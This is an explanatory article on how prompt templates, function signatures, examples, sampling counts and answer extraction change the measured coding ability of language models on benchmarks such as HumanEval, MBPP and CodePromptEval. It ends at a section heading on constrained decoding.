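# How prompts change measured coding ability: code templates, chain-of-thought and fair evaluation of language models

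## Coding scores, prompts and latent capability

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what text comes next. Such models have written working code since about 2021, and researchers measure how well they do it with benchmarks, which are fixed collections of programming tasks with an automatic check on each answer. The older name for this job is program synthesis, which means producing a program that meets a given specification. Here the specification is a short English description, a few examples of what the program should return, or both. The score is the share of tasks the model solves. It can change with how the evaluator words each task, how many tries they allow and how they extract the program from the model's output, even though people quote it as a property of the model alone.

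Two benchmarks from 2021 set the pattern. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval together with Codex, OpenAI's early code-writing model. HumanEval has 164 Python problems, written by hand because the model's training data already contained solutions to many existing ones. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) introduced MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems), which has 974 short beginner-level tasks written by crowd workers at Google, each with three test cases. In both benchmarks, the answer is a single self-contained function.

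HumanEval and MBPP leave the strongest models of 2026 little room to improve. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026) puts frontier models at or above 95% on both, though its most recent values are consensus estimates rather than single published scores, and it attributes most of the remaining errors to faulty tasks. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the top models score near the maximum and can no longer be separated statistically, and gives HumanEval as an example. At 95% on HumanEval's 164 tasks, the standard error of a score is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 164), about 1.7 percentage points. Two models with independent errors must therefore differ by nearly 5 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, and a model at 95% can gain only 5 points. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) keeps the extended versions, HumanEval+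 and MBPP+, only for comparison with earlier work. Single-function tests are still useful for studying the effects of prompts, because the tasks are small enough to read in full and much of the research on prompts used them when models had plenty of room to improve.

### One task from start to finish

One HumanEval task calls for a function that takes a list of whole numbers and returns the sum of the odd ones that stand in even positions. Slightly shortened, the model receives this:

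```
def solution(lst):
    """Sum the odd elements in even positions.
    solution([5, 8, 7, 1]) ==> 12
    solution([30, 13, 24, 321]) ==> 0
    """
```

The top line is the function signature, which gives the function's name and its arguments. The description between the quotation marks is the docstring. The prompt template, the fixed text that an evaluator wraps around every task, is almost empty here: a header where the task needs one, then signature and docstring. MBPP's template does more talking, opening with a line that addresses the model as an expert programmer. Codex simply continued the text, and a correct continuation can be a single line:

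```
    return sum(x for x in lst[::2] if x % 2 == 1)
```

The expression `lst[::2]` takes every second element, starting with the first, and the condition keeps the odd numbers among them.

A model trained to continue text may finish the requested function and then write another function, a comment or a print statement. The evaluator's software therefore needs a rule for picking the program out of the reply, a step called answer extraction. Chen and colleagues cut Codex's output as soon as a new line began with a comment sign or with one of the words `class`, `def`, `if` and `print`. That rule will not work for chat models, which usually surround their code with explanation.

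The software then runs the extracted function in an isolated environment against unit tests, which call it on known inputs and check the results. HumanEval has 7.7 tests per task on average, and the function must pass all of them for the task to count as solved. Even a correct function fails if it is named `sum_odd`, because the tests call `solution`. Each solved task adds 0.6 of a percentage point to the final score.

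A model can therefore have the right idea and still fail an item for several reasons. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists accidental instability in generation, ambiguous wording and trouble parsing the answer as reasons a single item may fail, and treats such a failure as an observation rather than a diagnosis.

### Counting attempts

Models usually choose each piece of text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a correct program on one try and an incorrect one on the next. Chen and colleagues estimated that one sample from the 12-billion-parameter Codex has a 0.17 chance of passing the list task above. The chance was 0.9 for an easier task, adding 1 to every element of a list, and 0.005 for one that involves decoding a scrambled string.

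The standard measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k generated programs passes all the tests. Pass@1, the most quoted version, is the share of tasks for which a single generated program does so. To estimate pass@k for one task, the evaluator generates n programs, with n at least as large as k, counts the c correct ones, and computes

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k programs that contain no correct one. Averaging over the tasks gives the benchmark score.

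Suppose 4 programs out of 10 are correct. Then pass@1 is 1 − 6/10, or 40%. For k = 5, C(6, 5) = 6 of the C(10, 5) = 252 possible groups contain only wrong programs, so pass@5 is 1 − 6/252, or 97.6%. Both scores come from the same model, prompt and ten programs. Chen and colleagues show that computing pass@5 directly from the observed success rate, as 1 − (1 − 0.4)⁵ = 92.2%, gives a biased estimate that is too low on average. They generated 200 programs per task to keep their own estimates steady.

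Scores rise sharply when a model is allowed more samples per problem. Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one sample per task and 70.2% with 100. Austin and colleagues' largest model, with 137 billion parameters, solved 58.4% of the MBPP test problems at least once in 80 samples, but only 16.8% of its individual samples were correct. The best temperature, which controls how random the samples are, also depends on k, the number of samples allowed. For one of the smaller Codex models, it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because a hundred varied samples are more likely to include a correct one than a hundred similar samples.

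### The elicitation gap

A coding score can be written as a function S(m, p, h), where m is the model, p is the prompt, and h is the rest of the harness, meaning the software around the model that supplies tools and memory, sets the number of attempts and extracts the answer. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) similarly separates a model's identity (such as its version and architecture) from its operating context (temperature, tools, query limits) and from the prompt template.

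Seemingly minor details of the test harness can affect measured coding ability. Coignion, Quinton and Rouvoy (2024), in *A Performance Study of LLM-Generated Code on Leetcode*, tested GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, on problems from a programming-practice site. Copilot can put a suggestion directly into the editor or list up to ten in a side panel, and the panel's suggestions were less often correct. The service also appeared to cache its answers, returning nearly identical programs for repeated requests in one session. They had to restart the plugin before every request, because otherwise ten attempts would have provided little more information than one.

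Now let S*(m) be the highest score that any setup is known to have reached with model m on the benchmark. The elicitation gap of a particular setup is

gap(m, p, h) = S*(m) − S(m, p, h).

Latent capability is ability that a model has but a given test does not bring out. The gap is the part of it that someone has already found. Work on closing the gap is called elicitation. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives as examples prompts that encourage planning, access to a command line or the internet, choosing the best of several answers, and having copies of the model criticise one another. AISI cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as training with five to twenty times more compute would have.

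Barnett and Thiergart (2024) report in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the buffer overflows, a class of memory error, in CyberSecEval 2, a test of finding and exploiting security flaws. When Google's Project Naptime gave the same model a new scaffold, meaning tools and a structured way of working, it exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% with several. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) conclude in *Frontier Lag* that a capability claim without its elicitation setup is a claim about a testing configuration. In their audit, only 21.2% of the full-text papers on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was on or off.

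Because nobody has tried every setup, S*(m) is a lower bound on ability. If a model writes correct programs under one setup, failing under another doesn't show that it lacks the ability. Even if it fails under every setup tried so far, the next one might work. Barnett and Thiergart go further and argue that failed elicitation is not strong evidence that an ability is missing, because there is no principled way to tell whether the elicitation was optimal. That seems slightly too strong. When a long and varied search stops producing gains, that is some evidence that the ability is missing, though no one knows how to quantify it.

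The lower bound is also only as good as the tests. Austin and colleagues wrote harder test cases for 50 MBPP problems, 33 of which their model had solved. Only 29 of those 33 solutions passed, so roughly 12% of the apparent solutions were wrong. Picking the highest of many noisy scores adds another error, because the top score tends to be partly luck. Rerunning the winning setup is the natural check.

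A model's best score may not be the right measure of its capability. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) give a philosophical account in which, roughly, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed if it "tried", meaning if it were actually working on the intended task and not, say, explaining the task to the user. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) instead defines a capability by average performance over a distribution of questions and prompts, which must stay above a baseline and hold up under small changes of wording. It calls an ability latent if prompting or steering (adjusting the model's internal activity) can elicit it, and absent if the model needs training to acquire it. This distinction is not always clear, since a little further training may bring out an existing ability rather than teach a new one.

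If a model solves a task with only one unusual phrasing out of five hundred, it has the ability if judged by its best score but not if judged by its average. The average is closer to what users experience, but it depends on which prompts the evaluator includes. The best score matters more to someone worried about what a determined person could get out of the model, because that person needs only one phrasing that works.

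### What a prompt can add

The definition of the gap is flawed because, if any setup is allowed, an evaluator can put the answers in the prompt and every model will score 100%. So before crediting a better prompt with uncovering latent capability, an evaluator has to check what the new text does. It can state the task more exactly, supply part of the solution, or trigger an ability the model already has.

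Without its examples, the list task is ambiguous because "even positions" depends on where counting starts. In the list [5, 8, 7, 1], counting from zero puts 5 and 7 in even positions, and the answer is 12. Counting from one puts 8 and 1 there, and the answer is 1. A good programmer could write either function. Adding the words "counting from zero" removes the ambiguity, and the resulting higher score is a better measurement of the same ability.

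Repairs of this kind can raise scores substantially. Austin and colleagues compared 100 MBPP problems before and after editing them by hand for clarity and consistency, and the 137-billion-parameter model went from solving 63% to solving 79%. Clearer wording doesn't account for all of that gain, because 30% of the problems also had their tests edited. The same model solved 43.2% of the MBPP test problems when the prompt supplied only the function's name, 55.2% with one test assertion (a line stating what a given call must return) and 58.4% with three. Most of the improvement came from the first assertion.

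Suppose the prompt is instead "Take every second element starting with the first, keep those that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 2, and add them up." This removes the ambiguity, but it also removes most of the problem, because the model only has to translate three steps into Python. Part of any gain is then due to the person who wrote the prompt. The same is true of help given after the model's first attempt. Austin and colleagues let people reply to the model's failed programs with short hints, and over four turns the share of problems solved rose from 30% to 65%. Some hints clarified vague descriptions and others pointed out mistakes, so the 65% measures a person and a model working together.

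Examples can cross this line unnoticed. MBPP's original prompt shows the same three assertions that later decide whether the program passes. One task was to recognise Woodall numbers, a particular integer sequence, and only one of its assertions used a number in the sequence, 383. The model wrote a function that checks whether the input equals 383. The equivalent for the list task would be a function that returns 12 when given [5, 8, 7, 1]. Austin and colleagues found that such cases were rare.

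Finally, the prompt might tell the model to work through one of the examples by hand before writing code, or put a solved problem about text strings before the task. Neither addition contains information about odd numbers or positions, so if the chance of a correct program rises above 0.17, the knowledge must already have been in the model.

Austin and colleagues found evidence of such an effect. They began each prompt with a few solved problems and varied which ones they used. With the best selection, the model solved 59.6% of the test tasks. With many others it solved far fewer, although no selection contained information about the test tasks. Another selection led the model to solve 19 problems that it missed with the best one. Counting a problem as solved if the model solved it with any selection raised the total to 66.4%. This gain of nearly 7 points suggests an elicitation gap, but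 some of it may come from extra attempts, because pooling the selections also pooled their samples. The solved examples could also mislead the model, and failed programs often contained a data structure from one of them.

A rough way to tell the cases apart is to imagine giving the added text to a competent programmer who is new to the task. If the text answers a question the programmer would have had to ask, it makes the task more exact. If it saves the programmer work, it gives away part of the solution. If it does neither and the model still improves, the improvement is elicitation. Real prompts mix all of these, and a published gain from "better prompting" often cannot be divided among them afterwards.

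### Which question the score answers

Chen and colleagues also trained Codex further on correct standalone functions to produce Codex-S. With one program per task, it solved 37.7% of HumanEval. When they generated 100 programs per task and submitted the one to which the model gave the highest average probability per token (roughly, per word fragment), it solved 44.5%. When they used the unit tests to choose from the 100, it solved 77.5%. All three are fair scores for the same model, and which one to quote depends on what the reader wants to know.

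To measure how the model performs in normal use, the relevant figure is 37.7%, because a programmer with an autocomplete tool sees one suggestion and has no hidden tests to sort good from bad. If the product ranks its candidates before showing one, the figure is 44.5%. Such a test should use plain wording and default settings, because users do not spend weeks tuning prompts.

When comparing one model with another, even treatment matters more than the absolute scores. Chen and colleagues compared Codex with two openly available models, GPT-Neo and GPT-J. They ran each of those two at two or three temperatures and reported its best result, so that a poorly chosen temperature would not count against it. Even treatment can mean giving every model the same prompt or giving each model its best prompt, and the two approaches can produce different rankings.

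Evaluators may also want to measure the best the model could do, using every legitimate aid. The 77.5% score comes closest to this, and it is the kind of measurement safety evaluators usually need. According to Barnett and Thiergart, arguments that a model is safe often assume that a model which shows no dangerous ability in testing is unlikely to do harm with it. For misuse, they say, this holds only if the evaluators are better than attackers at drawing the ability out. A carelessly written prompt makes a product look somewhat worse than it is in a test of everyday usefulness, but in a safety test it can lead evaluators to pass a dangerous model.

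## Telling the model what code structure to produce

Tests can only run code that has the interface they were written for. A function must have the right name, take the right arguments in the right order and return the right type of value. A whole program must read and print text in the right layout. A short English description of the task often doesn't specify these details.

One MBPP task asks for a function that finds the smallest missing element in a sorted array. A sensible answer would be:

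```
def smallest_missing(arr):
    n = 0
    while n in arr:
        n += 1
    return n
```

This function finds the right number for every list in the task's three tests, but it fails all three with a TypeError because it accepts one argument and the tests supply three. Calls such as `smallest_missing([0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6], 0, 6)` include the first and last index of the list, which the description doesn't mention. A programmer who had seen the line `def smallest_missing(arr, first, last):` could have ignored the two extra arguments and passed the tests.

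Other wrong guesses raise no error. Another MBPP task is to remove the first and last occurrence of a character from a string, and one test expects `remove_Occ("hello", "l")` to return "heo". If the model puts the character first and the string second, its function looks for "hello" inside "l", finds nothing and returns "l". The test log then shows a wrong answer, just as it would for faulty logic. A wrong return type has the same effect, so a function that returns the text "12" fails a test that expects the number 12.

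### Four ways to fix the interface

The lightest remedy is a function signature, which HumanEval gives for every task. Starter code goes further, supplying the necessary imports and helper functions and leaving only the body empty. Zi, Menon and Guha (2025), in *More Than a Score*, reproduce such a prompt from ParEval, a benchmark of scientific and parallel programming. The task is a prefix sum, or running total, which turns [1, 7, 4] into [1, 8, 12]. The prompt ends with this line of C++:

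```
void prefixSum(std::vector<double> const& x, std::vector<double> &output) {
```

The word `void` means the function returns nothing, so it has to write the totals into `output`. Many programmers would have returned a new list instead, and their code would not have worked with the tests.

Test assertions specify the interface by showing it in use. The line `assert solution([5, 8, 7, 1]) == 12` gives the function's name, the number of arguments and the types of the input and output, but it doesn't explain what the argument means.

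The fourth way is to ask for a complete program that reads standard input, the plain text the testing software feeds to it, and prints its answer. Function names and types then don't matter, and the same tests work for any programming language, but the program has to follow the expected text layout. One task on the UVa Online Judge, a programming-contest site, asks only whether one number is greater than, less than or equal to another. Its input starts with a line containing the number of pairs that follow, so a program that expects a pair on the first line will crash there even if it compares numbers correctly. Erfan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *From Natural Language to Verified Code*, removed such details by hand from 60 UVa problems. In their version of this task, the input is just two integers.

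### CodePromptEval: five elements in 32 combinations

Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Prompt Programming on Function-Level Code Generation*, measured how much a function signature helps when the prompt may also include other aids. They started from CoderEval, a benchmark of 230 functions from 43 Python projects, and dropped nine functions whose human-written solutions failed their own tests. Of the remaining 221, only 33 stand alone, and 144 use other code from the same class, file or project. The tasks are therefore closer to everyday programming than HumanEval's.

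Khojah and colleagues cut each description down to a statement of what the code should do. They then added some, all or none of these elements:

- the function signature
- two examples of inputs and outputs in words, one typical and one an edge case
- an instruction to think carefully and explain the answer step by step, which is zero-shot chain-of-thought
- a persona, namely a software developer who writes simple and clean code
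- a list of the packages available to the function

For one task, the bare description is "Convert nanoseconds to a time in fixed format." The signature, `hydrate_time(nanoseconds, tz=None)`, shows an optional second argument for the time zone, and the examples show that the output should look like 01:15:23+01:00. Hand-written examples can also mislead a model. In the version that Khojah and colleagues print as an illustration, the input for that output is 4523, which contradicts the description because 01:15:23 is 4,523 seconds after midnight, not 4,523 nanoseconds.

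Khojah and colleagues tested every combination of five prompt elements, each present or absent, on 221 tasks. The 32 combinations produced 7,072 prompts, which they ran three times on GPT-4o, Llama 3 (70 billion parameters) and Mistral Small (22 billion). In this design, called a full factorial experiment, each element appears in half of the combinations, alongside every possible selection of the others, so its effect can be separated from theirs.

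Averaged over all prompts, GPT-4o solved 52.2% of the tasks, Llama 3 solved 50.5% and Mistral 46.9%. GPT-4o did best with the signature and examples (57.5%) and worst with chain-of-thought alone (47.1%), a gap of 10.4 points, or about 23 of the 221 tasks. Adding both the examples and the step-by-step instruction to the signature raised the score by 0.1 of a point, which is less than one task, and using all five elements was worse than using only the signature and examples.

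The best and worst of 32 scores are partly a matter of luck, so the regression is better evidence than the ranking. In simplified form, it models the score as

pass@1 = b₀ + b₁·signature + b₂·examples + b₃·reasoning + b₄·persona + b₅·packages + interactions,

where each variable is 1 if the element is in the prompt and 0 if it is not. The coefficient b₁ estimates what the signature adds. An interaction term such as signature × examples equals 1 only when both elements are present, and its coefficient shows whether the pair does better or worse than the two separate effects would predict.

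The signature had a significant positive effect for all three models, and the examples did for GPT-4o and Llama 3 but not for Mistral. Chain-of-thought, the persona and the package list had no significant effect on any model. Although chain-of-thought alone came last for GPT-4o, the experiment as a whole doesn't show that asking for reasoning hurts. Combining the signature with the examples brought no reliable extra gain. Khojah and colleagues suggest that both supply much the same information about which arguments the function takes and what it should output.

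The types of failure support that explanation. Across all prompts, 29.0% of GPT-4o's functions crashed while running, 18.4% ran but gave wrong results, and only 0.4% were not valid Python. Without a signature in the prompt, failed functions more often ended in a TypeError, usually because the model had misjudged the number or order of the arguments, or in an ImportError, which means an attempt to load other code failed. With a signature, more of the failures were AssertionErrors, which occur when a function runs but returns the wrong answer. AssertionErrors made up 48.1% of the failures for the prompt with signature, examples and packages.

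Those percentages are shares of the failures, so the share of wrong answers goes up when crashes become rarer, even if the number of wrong answers stays the same. A crash also ends the run, which hides any faulty logic further on. Mistral's failures showed no clear pattern of this kind.

Khojah and colleagues also read 40 failed functions for tasks that had been solved with at least one other prompt. Some had the wrong number of arguments. Others were free-standing functions that should have been class methods, which the signature would have shown by listing `self` as the first argument. The examples mostly helped when the description left out edge cases or the output format.

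Before running the tests, the evaluators replaced the model's function name with the one the tests expected, so the gain can't have come from matching names. Without that step, models given no signature would have failed almost every task, and the signature would have looked far more valuable than it is. The expected name in the signature may still have helped by hinting at what the function should do.

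The wording of a prompt element also matters. When the package line said that the function "uses" the listed packages, models imported things they did not need. Khojah and colleagues reduced this problem by changing the line to say that the function has access to the packages but does not necessarily use them. Models still sometimes tried to import functions that did not exist when a package was local to the project or otherwise unfamiliar.

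Code was also less tidy when prompts included signatures or examples. Among functions that passed their tests, 71% of those written with examples alone lacked a docstring, compared with 22% of those written with a persona, chain-of-thought and packages combined. Harder tasks could explain part of the difference, since models may solve them only with the extra information, but Khojah and colleagues judged the difference too large for that to be the whole explanation.

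### MBPP's test assertions

MBPP uses assertions instead of a signature. In its original template, the list task from HumanEval would look like this:

```
You are an expert Python programmer, and here is your task: Add up the odd
numbers in even positions of a list. Your code should pass these tests:

assert solution([5, 8, 7, 1]) == 12
assert solution([30, 13, 24, 321]) == 0
assert solution([3, 3, 3, 3, 3]) == 9
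[BEGIN]
```

The model continues from [BEGIN]. Three solved problems in the same form precede this text, each ending in [DONE], so the model has seen where the code should start and stop. They are problems 2, 3 and 4 in the dataset, according to a copy of its README on GitVerse. EvalScope, an evaluation framework, uses this wording and the three solved problems by default, and takes the code from between the two markers if they are present. Its shortest MBPP prompt has 1,727 characters and the average one has 1,872, which suggests that most of the text is the same for every task.

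Austin and colleagues may have got most of the gain from the first assertion because a single call already shows the function's interface, including the number and types of its arguments. Further calls can only add information about behaviour, and Austin and colleagues concluded that the model mostly did not use the tests to reason about what the function should do.

Their hand-edits to the problems provide similar evidence. Some of the original tasks had odd signatures, such as taking a list and its length as two separate arguments. Across three model sizes, 38 problems were solved in one version of the dataset but not the other. In 15 of them, only the description had changed. Most of those edits added detail, and four concerned the signature, for example by stating that the function should return a list of lists. In seven others, only the tests had changed, and three of those edits altered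 the signature, for example by expecting a list instead of a string that looked like one. Nine of the 38 had no edits, so some of the differences were due to chance.

The choice of solved problems mattered more than the number of assertions, partly because of length. Some selections led the model to write long, repetitive programs, and long prompts left too little of its 512-token window for the answer. Short examples that used external libraries worked best. Current models can read far longer prompts, so space is largely no longer a problem, but they may well still imitate the examples.

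### How much description is enough

A signature fixes the interface, but the description must specify most of the behaviour. Zi and colleagues measured how detailed that description has to be. Their method, PartialOrderEval, keeps the signature the same and varies the description from nothing to a full account of the solution, which gives 41 prompts per task.

Zi and colleagues started with the most detailed prompt, in which GPT-4.1 described the reference solution step by step. Qwen3-8B condensed that description into seven summaries with limits between 10 and 200 words. They created 32 more versions by keeping randomly chosen paragraphs or deleting blocks of sentences. The last prompt had no description. They tested these prompts on HumanEval and on two sets of 60 ParEval tasks, one in ordinary C++ and one using OpenMP, a system for dividing work among processor cores. The models were four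 sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder and four Llama 3 models.

On HumanEval, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B solved 28.0% of the tasks from the signature alone, 79.9% with 50-word summaries, 86.0% with 100-word summaries and 92.1% with 200-word summaries. It solved 86.0% with the full descriptions and 86.6% with HumanEval's own prompts. Zi and colleagues take the drop from the 200-word summaries to the full descriptions as a hint that very long prompts can distract a model. The drop is ten tasks, with one program per task, so chance may account for some of it.

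The same model needed longer prompts on ParEval. On the ordinary C++ tasks it solved 80.0% with the original prompts, 90.0% with 150 words and 98.3% with the full description. On the OpenMP tasks it solved 48.3% from the signature alone, 66.7% with the original prompts, 80.0% with 200 words and 96.7% with the full description. The signature-only score is higher than on HumanEval, plausibly because a function name like `prefixSum` practically states the task.

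High scores with the most detailed prompts are weak evidence of hidden ability. The descriptions were written from the solutions, so a detailed one gives the model the algorithm. Zi and colleagues also required that Qwen2.5-Coder-14B solve each task at least 80% of the time with the full description, and they edited or regenerated 25 ParEval prompts that fell short, so that model was bound to score high. The more useful finding is that scores on small, familiar functions leveled off once the prompt had about 100 words beyond the signature. Anyone who sees a model fail with much less than that should check the prompt first.

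Zi and colleagues also found that as the word limit rose, more of the summaries described inputs and outputs, edge cases, core behaviour and implementation steps. Describing inputs, outputs and edge cases makes a task more exact, while listing implementation steps gives away part of the solution. The researchers didn't remove each kind of detail separately, so the experiment can't show which kinds raised the scores.

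More detail in a prompt does not always help. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) compares complete and under-specified task descriptions on ten models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. On LiveCodeBench, the harder of its two benchmarks, altering the prompts consistently improved correctness. The study is exploratory and concerns the wording of tasks. Leaving out the interface is a different problem, which can make a correct program fail.

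### A signature in a rarer language

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. The programmer writes postconditions stating what a method must achieve, and the verifier tries to prove that the code meets them for every possible input. There is little Dafny code for models to learn from. In *Towards AI-Assisted Synthesis of Verified Dafny Methods*, Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2024) translated 178 MBPP problems for Dafny and gave them to GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2 with three kinds of prompt. The first had only the problem description, and the second added a signature and three tests. The third showed five similar solved problems, each worked through in steps from signature to postconditions to code. The prompts follow MBPP's pattern, with a code fence in place of the two markers.

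Counting a problem as verified if any of five attempts succeeded, GPT-4 produced these results out of 178:

| Prompt | Verified | Verified, with postconditions | Verified, with postconditions that captured the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 104 | 56 | 34 |
| Signature and tests added | 95 | 30 | 18 |
| Solved problems in steps | 114 | 114 | 103 |

Misu and colleagues emphasise the rates in the last column, which are 19%, 10% and 58%. A method without postconditions passes the verifier easily because there are no claims about its result to prove. Adding the signature and tests therefore made GPT-4 worse at the most important part of the task, even though the number of verified methods fell only slightly.

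One likely cause is that the signature gave the method's name, arguments and return value but no postcondition, so a model could treat it as the complete heading and not add one. The signature was also less useful than in Python, where a function with its arguments in the wrong order fails the hidden tests. The Dafny verifier checks the code against the specification the model wrote, so the model can choose any interface. PaLM-2 produced no verified methods from the description and 12 with the signature and tests, but only one of the 12 had a postcondition.

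Erfan and colleagues got a different result with newer models, testing seven open ones on 11 of their rewritten UVa problems. GPT-OSS-120B solved none of the problems without a signature at any of five temperatures, but up to seven with one. Of its 564 runs without a signature, 435 ended in syntax errors. Erfan and colleagues say such errors typically involve misused keywords or Python-style indentation. The signature, a single line of correct Dafny, may have helped this model by showing it what the language looks like. Gemma 4 31B gained less, solving six problems without a signature and seven with one.

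Eleven problems is a very small sample, and the results are unstable. At one temperature Gemma solved five problems within three attempts but only three within five, which can happen only if the two figures come from separate runs. A change of two problems can therefore be noise. GPT-OSS-120B's rise from zero to seven is probably real, but its exact size is unreliable.

### Whether a signature gives away part of the answer

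Choosing what a function should accept and return is part of programming, and an evaluator who supplies the signature has done that part for the model. The default `tz=None` also reveals that the time zone is optional, and the return type `bool` limits the possible answers to two. *GP and LLMs for Program Synthesis* (Hernandez, Saini and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier comparison by Murr and colleagues of four kinds of prompt: a description, a description with tests, tests alone, and tests with a generic function name. Models solved the fewest problems when the function name was generic, which suggests that they had been getting part of the task from the name.

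Without a signature, though, the task is underspecified. Even a skilled programmer couldn't infer the two extra arguments of `smallest_missing`, and the one-argument version is arguably the better design. A stronger model can guess common conventions more often, but it can't work out an arbitrary choice that exists only in the hidden tests. Measuring interface design requires a check that accepts any reasonable interface, such as a human reviewer, because a model can pass tests written for one particular interface by guessing its arguments correctly.

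When tests call a function directly, the case for giving the signature is stronger than the objection to it. The objection still applies to names, but an evaluator can measure their effect by running the tasks twice, once with the original names and once with neutral ones like `f(a, b)`, while stating the order and types of the arguments both times. The difference between the two scores estimates how much the original names help the model. CodePromptEval doesn't separate the effect of names from that of argument order and types, so some of its gain from signatures may come from descriptive names.

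Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-4o 25 tasks with a description, input-output examples, or both, and varied the number of examples between 50 and 200. With examples alone, the model solved fewer tasks when it had fewer examples. When the prompt also included a description, having fewer examples did not have this effect. Examples alone can specify a task, but it takes many of them, and a clear description with a few examples is usually enough.

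### When the model already knows the task

A model that isn't given the specification may have memorised it, rather than having to guess. Karmakar and D'Ambros (2022), in *Codex Hacks HackerRank*, tested Codex on 115 Python problems from HackerRank, a programming practice site where solutions must follow a set layout for input and output. Given the full problem text, Codex solved 111 at the first attempt.

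The experimenters then removed the input and output specifications from 100 problems that needed them, and Codex still passed 84. A few such layouts are easy to guess, since many contest problems begin with a count followed by that many lines. In the next experiment, Codex saw only the first sentence of each of 88 problems, which did not state the objective. It still solved 33, which is harder to explain by guessable layouts. One of these sentences said only that a Dr. John Wesley had a spreadsheet of student IDs, marks, classes and names. Codex wrote a program that read the input in the right format and computed the average mark, as the original problem required.

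Finally, they changed the objective of 20 problems, for example by asking for the product of the elements of a set instead of the sum. Codex solved three. Difficulty probably doesn't explain the failures, because multiplying is no harder than adding and Codex often returned the solution to the original problem.

Memorisation like this distorts comparisons between prompts. If a model has seen a task with its solution, leaving out the signature barely lowers its score, so the signature seems unimportant. The signature can also help the model recall the solution, and the gain then looks like the benefit of a clearer specification. HumanEval has been public since 2021, so the 28% of its tasks that Qwen2.5-Coder-14B solved from signatures alone could reflect recall as well as useful information in the signatures. A heading like `solution(lst)` doesn't mention odd numbers or even positions, so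 a model that solved the list task from it would almost certainly be recalling the solution.

Khojah and colleagues checked CodePromptEval for memorisation by comparing the generated functions with existing code. For every model, 85% of the functions scored below 0.4 on a similarity scale that runs to 1, and none scored above 0.7. Word-for-word copying is therefore unlikely, but they note that the method can miss a function with the same structure and different wording. Prompts with signatures produced code closer to the human solutions, perhaps because the signatures narrowed the choice of designs or because the models partly recalled the solutions. Codex is several generations old, so we can infer little about current models from its results, but any later model trained on public code could have the same problem. The simplest check is still to alter the task and see whether the answer changes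 with it.

### Choosing the structure

A workable rule is to state everything the tests assume that a careful programmer could not infer from the description, and nothing else. If the tests call a function, the prompt should give its signature, including types and the form of the return value, and starter code if the function depends on imports or helpers. If the tests run a whole program, the prompt should describe the exact input and output format and include one sample. The prompt should include examples when edge cases or output formats are unclear, and these should differ from the cases used for scoring. For a language that is rare in the model's training data, the heading should contain every part the checker needs, including a place for postconditions if the language has them. The prompt should leave out the steps of the algorithm unless the evaluator wants to measure how well the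 model translates them into code.

Someone who has not seen the tests can check the prompt by writing a solution from it alone. If that solution is correct but fails the tests, the prompt is missing part of the interface.

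## Choosing the answer format and extracting the code

A model can be given the exact interface, write a correct program and still fail the item, because the tests run on whatever text the evaluator's software extracts from the reply. The evaluator therefore has to choose the answer format and the extraction rule together.

Chat models usually put code between two lines of three backticks. The software searches the reply for these lines and keeps the text between them. A model that only continues text needs a stop marker, which can be a rule like the one for Codex or a closing word such as MBPP's [DONE].

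JSON is a text format for data with named fields, so the software can read the code straight from a field. For the list task from HumanEval, a reply could look like this:

```
{"explanation": "Add up the odd numbers at even indexes.",
 "code": "def solution(lst):\n    return sum(x for x in lst[::2] if x % 2 == 1)"}
```

Inside a JSON field, a line break has to appear as `\n`, a quotation mark as `\"` and a backslash as `\\`. These substitutions are called escapes, and the software reverses them when it reads the field. If the task is to change an existing file, the model can also return an edit, which contains only the new lines and where they go.

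### How extraction fails

The table shows what can happen to the list task in Python, where the tests call `solution`.

| What happens | What the log shows |
|---|---|
| The reply has no marked block, and the software extracts nothing | NameError, because `solution` doesn't exist |
| The reply has no marked block, and the software runs all of it, explanation included | SyntaxError |
| The function is in one block and a sample call in another, and the software takes the last block | NameError |
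| A faulty draft is in one block and the corrected version in another, and the software takes the first block | Wrong answer |
| The reply reaches the token limit in the middle of a line | Usually SyntaxError |
| The reply reaches the token limit just before the `return` line | Wrong answer, because the function returns nothing |
| The stop rule cuts off a helper function written after the main one | NameError |
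| The JSON contains an invalid escape | No program at all |
| The JSON is valid, but the code inside it lacks an escape it needed | Often SyntaxError |

Among failures caused by the answer format or code extraction, wrong answers are the hardest to notice because they look like faulty reasoning. A results file that records only pass or fail doesn't show what caused a failure.

The last two rows are easy to confuse. *LLMs are bad at returning code in JSON* (2024), published by the makers of the terminal coding assistant Aider, includes a real case. GPT-4o wrote a line of Python with the word "There'll" inside a single-quoted string, and the apostrophe ended the string too early. Python needed a backslash before the apostrophe, and JSON needed that backslash doubled. The model left out both backslashes, which produced valid JSON containing invalid Python. A single backslash would have made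 the JSON invalid.

Choices about generation and clean-up can change a score by more than the difference between two models. In *dQwen3.5*, Xue, Rout and colleagues (2026) rescored four published models with their own setup. Across 18 comparisons, the median difference from the published scores was about two points, but Dream-7B solved 44.5% of HumanEval, compared with the published 57.9%. The published run used a shorter limit of 512 tokens, some randomness in sampling, no stop rule and a separate program to clean up the code. The comparison doesn't show how much each of these contributed.

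### Constrained decoding

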